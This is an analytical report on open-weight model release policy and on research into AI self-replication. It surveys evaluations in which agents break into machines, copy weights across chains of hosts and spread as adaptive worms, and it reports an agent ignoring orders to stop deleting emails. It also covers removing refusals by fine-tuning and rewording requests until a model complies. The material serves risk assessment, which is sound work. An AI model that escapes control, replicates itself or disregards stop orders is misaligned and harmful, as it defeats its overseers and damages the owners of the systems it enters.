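Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness can tighten the race between developers. It mainly considers the publication of code and research, so the argument applies only in part to weights. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the leader. If a safety method then takes six months to build and test after the AI itself works, a developer with a year's lead could accept the delay and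 stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Published weights could narrow the leader's advantage too, though probably by less, given what it costs to train a better model.

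Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. He expected it to do more good than harm in the near term, and to make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Outsiders could help with safety, where their independence is especially valuable because developers get less objective feedback on an AI's safety than on its abilities, and so can more easily fool themselves about it. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits no matter who builds advanced AI first.

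Bostrom therefore treated different kinds of openness separately. He strongly favoured sharing safety techniques, but thought that sharing code and research late in the race could be dangerous. A developer could start open and close later, but openness it can reverse is not a reliable promise to share the benefits. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and others concerned with AI safety disagreed about openness at the time. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people had good reason to fear concentrated power over advanced AI.

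### Agents that no company can switch off

AI agents are also a concern. An agent built on public weights can copy itself without having to steal them, and if it gets out of control, the model's developer can't stop it by closing an account or shutting down a server.

*On the Loose* (2026), by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They reached the internet and other companies' networks, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. Ball expects that agents will eventually keep their weights in many places and pay for their own computing. He calls such agents "self-sovereign", a term he borrows from the researcher Dawn Song. It covers roughly what other researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation, plus the ability to decide what to do. A capable agent might protect its access to a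 computer even if it were not conscious and did not fear death, because losing that access would interfere with almost any long task.

Ball thinks that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities, which is a judgement rather than a test result.

David Krueger (2026), in *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, a column for the Guardian, proposes a more drastic measure than withholding models. He wants enforceable international limits on how capable AI can become, which would restrict closed developers as well. Krueger is a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He argues that agents that seem safe when tested alone may behave dangerously among other agents, in conditions developers can't reproduce in a test. His main example is Moltbook, a website where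 AI agents post messages to one another. He also argues that it will be hard to stop people from handing control to agents, because the software for turning a chatbot into an agent is already open, as are powerful models such as DeepSeek's. Three weeks later, in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling the chips it requires.

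Krueger's examples are less alarming than his conclusion. One Moltbook post proposed a "total purge" of humanity, but he suspects it was a joke. In another example, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw her agent start deleting her emails and ignore her orders to stop, so she ran to her computer and stopped it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as a humanising metaphor that obscures important issues. Breakthrough Journal likewise sees little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but an agent can be hard to stop without volition, just as a computer worm can.

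Yue could stop her agent because she controlled the machine it was using, and the owners or hosts of most agents built on open models can do the same. But once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer stop every copy at once. An uncontrolled agent would still have to keep finding machines whose owners didn't notice it or didn't object.

Some researchers think that more capable closed models would deal with such agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, told the forum writer that by the time somebody published a dangerous model, an "army of superintelligences" would probably detect and stop any terrorists who used it. Alexander expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. By Raschka's count in December 2026, the best open model was only about three months behind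 publicly available closed models.

The forum writer has two objections. First, finding every dangerous user would require surveillance of people who run open models worldwide. No country could impose that alone, and many people, including Amodei, would consider it a danger in itself. Second, models are already beginning to help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences doesn't exist.

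Bostrom also objected to the hope, shared by Goertzel, Pitt and Altman, that many AIs would keep one another in check. Even a lasting balance among AIs might not help people, just as competition among modern humans throughout prehistory did little to help the other human species.

How urgent this is depends on whether AI agents can fully escape. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) reported that agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

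## Positions in between: release that depends on what a model can do

Few critics of open models want to end them, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter opposed "premature" restrictions, which does not rule out later ones. Both groups could accept a rule that lets developers release models freely unless the models have certain dangerous abilities, in which case developers would withhold or delay them. A delay would give defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before everyone has a model that can attack it.

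Such a rule needs a list of dangerous abilities, tests for them, a threshold and a consequence for models that reach it. It also needs a margin for error, because people keep improving a model after its release. Anthropic struggled to set a comparable margin for its own closed models. Its first safety policy, from 2023, called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company conceded that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

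### Marginal risk

One way to decide whether to withhold a model is to estimate how much harm its release would add beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face.

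Their framework has six steps, adapted from computer security. MiniMax's M4, the model that attacked its developer's own infrastructure and whose weights the company hopes to publish, shows how they work:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. For M4, the threat might be a small criminal gang that uses the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital networks.
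2. Work out how much risk there is without open models. Attackers already have fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into.
3. List the existing defences. Hospitals can layer their protections so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything, and software companies can pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. MiniMax's account suggests that M4 can exploit several flaws in sequence, but not that the gang would succeed more often with M4 than with models it can already download. To find out, someone would have to try each model against the same simulated networks.
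5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They could use M4 to find the flaws first, but that helps only if hospitals install the repairs in time.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't change the balance dramatically. The second assumption is much less safe for a model like M4.

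The framework gives a clear answer when the comparison is easy. Releasing a model that only repeats biological information already on Wikipedia adds little risk. Open image models clearly add risk, because they let people with no skill make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of these models run on a phone, and there are already victims. Kapoor and colleagues still didn't conclude that developers should withhold image models, which had already spread too far. They favoured action against versions tailored to making such images and against the distribution of the images.

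Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyber risk. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But their standard puts the burden of proof on people who want to withhold a model, and evidence of actual misuse usually comes only after release. They also chose not to consider AI takeover, and the framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet, so it can't settle whether to release a model that might become an uncontrolled agent. It also doesn't provide a way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

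### When small steps add up

The answer also depends on what M4 is compared with. Suppose the gang breaks into 4% of its targets with no AI, 20% with the best existing open model and 24% with M4. M4 then adds four percentage points over the existing model and twenty over no AI. The four-point increase is relevant to whether withholding M4 would help, and the twenty-point increase to how much danger hospitals now face.

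Suppose the rise from 4% to 20% came from four earlier releases that each added four points. A rule allowing any release that adds five points or fewer would have permitted all four, and M4 as well. The gang's success rate would have risen sixfold without any developer breaking the rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A fixed baseline solves this problem because the comparison stays the same however many models come out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses one for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

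But a fixed baseline can also lead a developer to withhold a model when an equally capable one is already public. Withholding it then deprives people of its uses and hardly slows an attacker. A fixed baseline therefore works much better if all the leading developers follow it.

### The gpt-oss test

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with them. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it can do once somebody removes the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained harmful versions of the gpt-oss models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

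They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expertise in training and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Playing this role, they fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing desired outputs. They first rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none of them. This didn't reduce its general abilities.

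They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

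OpenAI had already rated o3, a closed model, below its High level in both fields. If the harmful versions of gpt-oss were weaker than o3, they were presumably below High too. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to see what its release would add.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on the other internal tests. It couldn't match human experts at finding errors in protocols. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

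The cyber training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges, and on simulated networks every model, including o3, failed completely unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice them.

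Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but didn't substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they may have overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited and their harness was simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The margin in biology was also thin, since OpenAI had just begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

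They also recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear step up. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations instead objected that comparison with existing models is a "moving target", and pointed out that OpenAI had applied its own framework without outside oversight. SecureBio had helped with some of the testing, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant and whether to publish.

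### Shared thresholds and tiers of access

In their 2025 report for the Centre, Özcan and colleagues proposed common standards to replace these private decisions. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would have to present evidence that a release was safe, and the most capable models would face the strictest conditions:

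| Kind of model | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Below the risk thresholds | Anyone could download the weights |
| Above a threshold, but valuable to science | Approved researchers could download the weights, or use the model in a controlled environment without receiving them |
| Too dangerous for any form of open release | Nobody outside the developer would receive the weights |

The example cited for the middle tier is UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data under security rules. Experience with AI models is less encouraging. Meta offered the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked. A controlled environment avoids this risk because the weights never leave it.

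Özcan and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should lie, and their examples show why setting them is difficult. They describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked at general language models and was far more alarmed.

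Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistent standards. They may be right, but general benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so regulators would need to test for that directly.

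### Amodei's position

Amodei took a middle position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This threat doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have seriously flawed goals. He thinks open models may be riskier here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate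 American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead. First, the United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Second, it should act against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite the chip shortage. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety testing before release, while less capable models would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to it. Amodei thinks China may agree to testing for biological weapons risks, because those weapons threaten it too.

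He agreed with much of the July letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a likely exception.

Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), once Google and OpenAI signed the letter, Anthropic was the only one of the three defending the closed business model that they all still depend on. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He said he had held the same views for years.

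His opposition to a ban reasonably answers the charge that he wants one. It does less to answer the broader suspicion, because his other proposals could also help Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models. Anthropic already tests its own models, so a testing requirement would add relatively little to its work. The exemption for less capable models would protect most startups, but perhaps not one about to catch up with the leading companies. None of this shows that the measures are wrong, which depends on whether they reduce the risk.

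Testing open and closed models by the same standard is also difficult. Examiners who test an open model with its refusals in place will underestimate the danger, because users can remove them. But if examiners remove the refusals from both kinds of model, a closed developer can fairly object that its monitoring would still be in place. An equal standard would have to count only the safeguards that still work after release, so a test for open models would look much like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Amodei wants to use testing to determine whether open models pose a greater risk, but he doesn't specify what result should stop a release.

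### A threshold for self-replication

The same approach could apply to self-copying. Examiners might remove a model's refusals, give it a good harness and instruct it to set up a working copy on another machine in an isolated network. If it succeeded in more than, say, one attempt in ten, the developer would have to keep the weights private. If the model was already closed, the developer might have to secure the weights more tightly and monitor agents more closely.

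The difficulty of the task matters as much as the pass mark. Copying files to a machine for which the agent already has the password is much easier than breaking into a well-defended one, and success at either task doesn't show that the copy could pay for its computing or survive an attempt to remove it. A threshold based on an easy task would block the release of many harmless models, while one based on long-term survival might take effect too late.

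Anthropic and OpenAI both once had a threshold for autonomous replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, describes how both companies moved away from it. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a set of stronger protections. Version 2.0, from October 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require those protections, and by Palisade's account version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so this ability no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

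OpenAI's policy confirms the second part of this account. The company used to track "model autonomy" as one category. The 2025 version still tracks AI self-improvement but makes autonomous replication and adaptation a research category, which the company plans to start tracking if the risk becomes clearer.

OpenAI's stated reason is that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm isn't mature enough. The company tracks a risk only if there is a plausible route to harm, the ability can be measured, the harm would be severe, the danger didn't exist before advanced AI, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Severity is probably the hardest of these to establish for replication, because any damage would come from what the model does after it is copied.

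The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks this approach is doomed because it defends only against dangers that somebody can describe in detail. His objection is strongest for agents that might find ways to cause harm that nobody foresaw. But without some account of the harm, it is hard to know what to test for or where to set the threshold.

OpenAI still considers the danger to some extent. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists being unable to shut down a model as a loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also excludes cases that rely on abilities it tracks elsewhere, so a model that spread by hacking would come under the cyber category, which can still delay a release. But that category sets a higher bar. A model reaches High in cyber if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and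 exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks. Palisade's agents broke into deliberately weak servers, so a model could pass a simple replication test without reaching High.

Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Its public version history describes version 3.0 of the policy as a comprehensive rewrite, but the notes on that version and later ones up to May 2026 don't mention replication. The new policy relies more on reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models, and it keeps a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic could discuss replication in one of those reports, but according to Palisade, the ability to replicate no longer triggers ASL-3 protections by itself.

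Each policy is voluntary and covers only the company's own models, so even a strict replication threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't apply to the open models from Moonshot or Z.ai.

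## Can an AI system copy itself to other machines?

Researchers have tested self-copying since 2023 and made the tests harder as models improved. The earliest tests covered separate skills. Later ones required a complete working copy, at first on a machine the agent could already use and, from 2026, on machines it had to break into. In nearly all the tests, researchers told the agent to copy itself, so the results measure whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so without being told.

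### Early tests

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Most tests at the time used multiple-choice questions or short programming problems, which revealed little about what a model might do with a real computer. The Center's researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them practical tasks of the kind a self-copying agent would face. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

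In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open models could do the whole task. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the team put each model in a harness, told it to replicate, and ran ten trials. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, produced a separate working copy in five trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, did so in nine. The agents handled some unexpected problems, for example by ending programs that conflicted with theirs or restarting the machine. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For five successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

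In March 2025, the Fudan researchers extended the work to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They counted a trial as a success only if the new model and its harness were both running, answered requests, and kept working without the original. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion, and no model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, succeeded.

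OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the same process and reported minimal risk. The harness may explain some of the difference. Pan and colleagues had the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead before each action. They published their design, whereas the companies had released few details of theirs. But the Fudan task was also easier than it sounds, because the agent already had access to the target, a container (a walled-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer). The agent had to transfer the files, install whatever was missing and start the copy. This tested its system administration skills, but not whether it could get access to a machine in the first place.

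### Many skills, tested one by one

The British government's AI Security Institute included that earlier step in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), who built it, divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever they are stored, setting up a copy on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. One group of tasks tests whether an agent can launch copies of itself across a network and whether each copy can do the same. The tests ran in a closed environment and, according to the institute, used simulated payment companies and cloud providers whenever possible.

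Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of its components and were improving quickly. In the best known result, which Air and colleagues at Palisade cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

That score is generous because it counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 52% (1 − 0.93^10). Ten attempts are reasonable for a task like installing software, where a failure only wastes time. They are less reasonable for passing an identity check, since a bank or cloud provider might block an applicant after the first few failures.

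The institute has since reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. These tests cover component tasks. If a system succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, it would complete the whole sequence only about 13% of the time. The stages may also be harder in combination, because a small mistake in one, such as a misplaced file, can cause a failure two stages later.

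### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade combined the stages and added a break-in. They put the agent on one machine and gave it the address of another, which ran a small web application with one deliberate flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, and take control of the machine. It then had to install a model, its inference software and a harness there. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments across the whole project.

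The open models copied themselves, but Claude and GPT couldn't because their weights stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. They installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, instead. A successful run by Claude produced a new Qwen agent rather than a second Claude. Anthropic could have stopped the Claude agent by closing an account, but that wouldn't have affected the Qwen agent.

| Model | What it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, counting refusals as failures |
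|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
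| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This makes a large difference for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Leaving out refusals makes sense for open models, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. For closed models, refusals are a real but unreliable obstacle. Air and colleagues worded the same request in many ways and found that refusals were inconsistent, so a determined user could keep rewording a request until the model complied.

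Qwen3.6-27B had the best result for a model copying itself. It is less than a quarter the size of Qwen3.5-122B and runs on one data-centre chip. With 48 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 22% to 47%.

Most of the failures came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got an answer from the copy in two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time, transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, and got an answer in six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29. So Anthropic's models improved from 6% to 81% in nine months almost entirely by getting better at installing software. Because developers have ordinary reasons to want this skill, the ability to replicate will probably keep improving even if nobody aims for it. The 81% is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would do against a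 well-protected server, because Opus 4, released nine months earlier, broke into the target every time.

Some agents took a shortcut that nobody had suggested and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

### Copies of copies

One successful copy doesn't show that the copy can make another, so Air and colleagues saved the successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack a second target, then repeated this with a third. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second (10 of 114 attempts) and 6% on the third (6 of 94). At those rates, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries, though an agent that fails can often try again.

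The copies gained full control of the second target in 94% of attempts and of the third in 96%, compared with 64% for the first, although the three targets had different flaws and may not have been equally hard to break into. The copies had more trouble transferring and starting the model, perhaps partly because each had to work with whatever arrangement of files the previous agent had left.

Palisade also ran a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and harness, passed on the instruction and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there took over the fourth. Each target had a different flaw, and the instruction contained no information about how to exploit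 any of them. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still able to continue.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of an open model spreading by itself over several generations, but it is a single chain, reported without a success rate. The researchers had set up each machine to lead to the next target, and every target had a powerful enough chip.

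### What security experts made of it

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thought Palisade had probably achieved a first, but he compared its test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him telling the Guardian that the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also thought sending 100 gigabytes across a network after every break-in would give the agent away.

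Air and colleagues concede most of the first point. Their targets had no firewall for the web application, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. The application could also reach the stored login details, which is rare in practice, so a real attacker would usually need several more steps. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips, can be reached from the internet and have a flaw the model can exploit. Their experiments didn't test this.

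Whether anyone would notice the transfer depends on the network. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and a sudden transfer of that size to a minor server on an office network should raise an alarm. But the copy can run only on a machine with data-centre chips, and the owners of such machines routinely move large models around. Smaller models are also harder to notice. Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

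Other experts questioned the significance of the result more than the method. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says the agent carried out "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". He expects criminals to use agents to speed up familiar attacks well before any model spreads freely across the internet. He adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate this way because it needs too much hardware. That seems right about the largest models, but the Palisade result that matters most for uncontrolled spread came from one of the smallest models tested.

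### A worm that finds its own targets

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested the step that Palisade had left out. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. They released one agent into it without telling it what the machines were or how to enter them. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip.

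The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Each generation of the worm consists of the copies launched by the one before, and the longest chains reached a seventh generation.

The worm did this even though only 44% of its attempts to break into a machine succeeded. Most failures happened because the model wrote faulty code after choosing a sensible approach. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later. If attempts were independent, a 44% chance would become 69% after two attempts and 82% after three. They weren't fully independent, since the worm failed every time on some machines, but repeated attempts made up for much of the model's unreliability. This affects how to interpret all the other results, because a success rate of 10% or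 20% per attempt may be enough for an agent that can keep trying without attracting attention.

The worm also exploited flaws that the model could not have learned about in training. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and gave the worm access to the published information about those flaws. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

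On most machines, however, the worm installed only its harness, which sent requests to a model elsewhere. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have a chip that could run the model, and even those relied on a shared pool during the main experiment because the researchers had a limited number of chips. In a separate test on machines with their own chips, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts. So the study has good evidence that the worm can spread across a network and that it can copy a model, but the evidence comes from different experiments.

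The researchers also helped the worm copy itself. In early versions, the model kept making mistakes when it installed the software, so they wrote tools that automated most of the work, and the model stepped in when something went wrong. With these tools, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it had broken into. Palisade's agents had only general-purpose tools. The special tools make the Toronto result less informative about the risk that an agent might spread on its own initiative, because such an agent would have to write them itself. They matter little for the risk that a person builds and releases a worm, since that person could write the tools in advance.

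Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their network was artificially vulnerable. Every machine had at least one flaw and none ran defensive software, so the worm never had to search for a few weak machines among many strong ones or avoid being noticed. They withheld much of the harness's design to avoid helping criminals. This also makes the result harder to check, though they plan to give vetted researchers access. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

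### Cheap household devices

Both of these studies relied on data-centre chips, which most machines on the internet don't have. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers examined whether AI could spread over cheap household devices instead. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), concluded that small models may be "months away" from doing so. They inferred this from several experiments, none of which showed it directly.

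One experiment tested whether the hardware is good enough. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, so they divided the model among all 15. The model ran, but according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, it produced only 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) per second. At that speed, an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 English words, would take 17 minutes. People installed the model, so the experiment shows that a group of such devices can run a useful model, but not whether an agent could set one up.

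In another experiment, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters had to install a small Llama model on nine kinds of hardware, from a gaming graphics card to a hobbyist's circuit board, and succeeded on eight. It did better when it could leave notes for later generations. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account, reports a success rate of 45% in the first generation and 61% to 84% in later ones. A worm that passes on notes could therefore improve as it spreads without any change to its weights.

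A third experiment tested the full sequence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, move to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, the large open model from Z.ai, was the only open model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

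GLM-5.2 installed a Llama model with eight billion parameters, not a copy of itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to Anthropic, says GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. This is plausible, because GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a device of this kind. If so, whoever ran the server could presumably have stopped the spread by switching it off. The Llama models left behind would have kept running, but no small model in the study could carry out the full sequence.

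The break-in was also trivial because the imitation devices accepted commands from anyone, with no password. Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and nothing guarded the target machines.

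The complaint about the instructions is the weakest, because a test of capability has to tell the agent what to do. The unguarded machines are less artificial than they sound, at least for the cheapest devices. Researchers at the security company Synthient found that some television boxes leave the factory with this kind of access open, according to Centrum.cz, and Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), has exploited them on a large scale. But properly configured Android devices don't accept strangers' commands, so the result can't be extended to household devices in general. Kurtzer is also right about the headline. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic itself stressed that it had not shown an AI spreading across real household devices.

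Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 13 simulated multi-stage attacks to carry out. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. An open model that can spread easily through poorly secured machines may therefore still fail to break into most networks with some defences, though Astra's result suggests that this could change when open models catch up.

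### The forecast for the end of 2026

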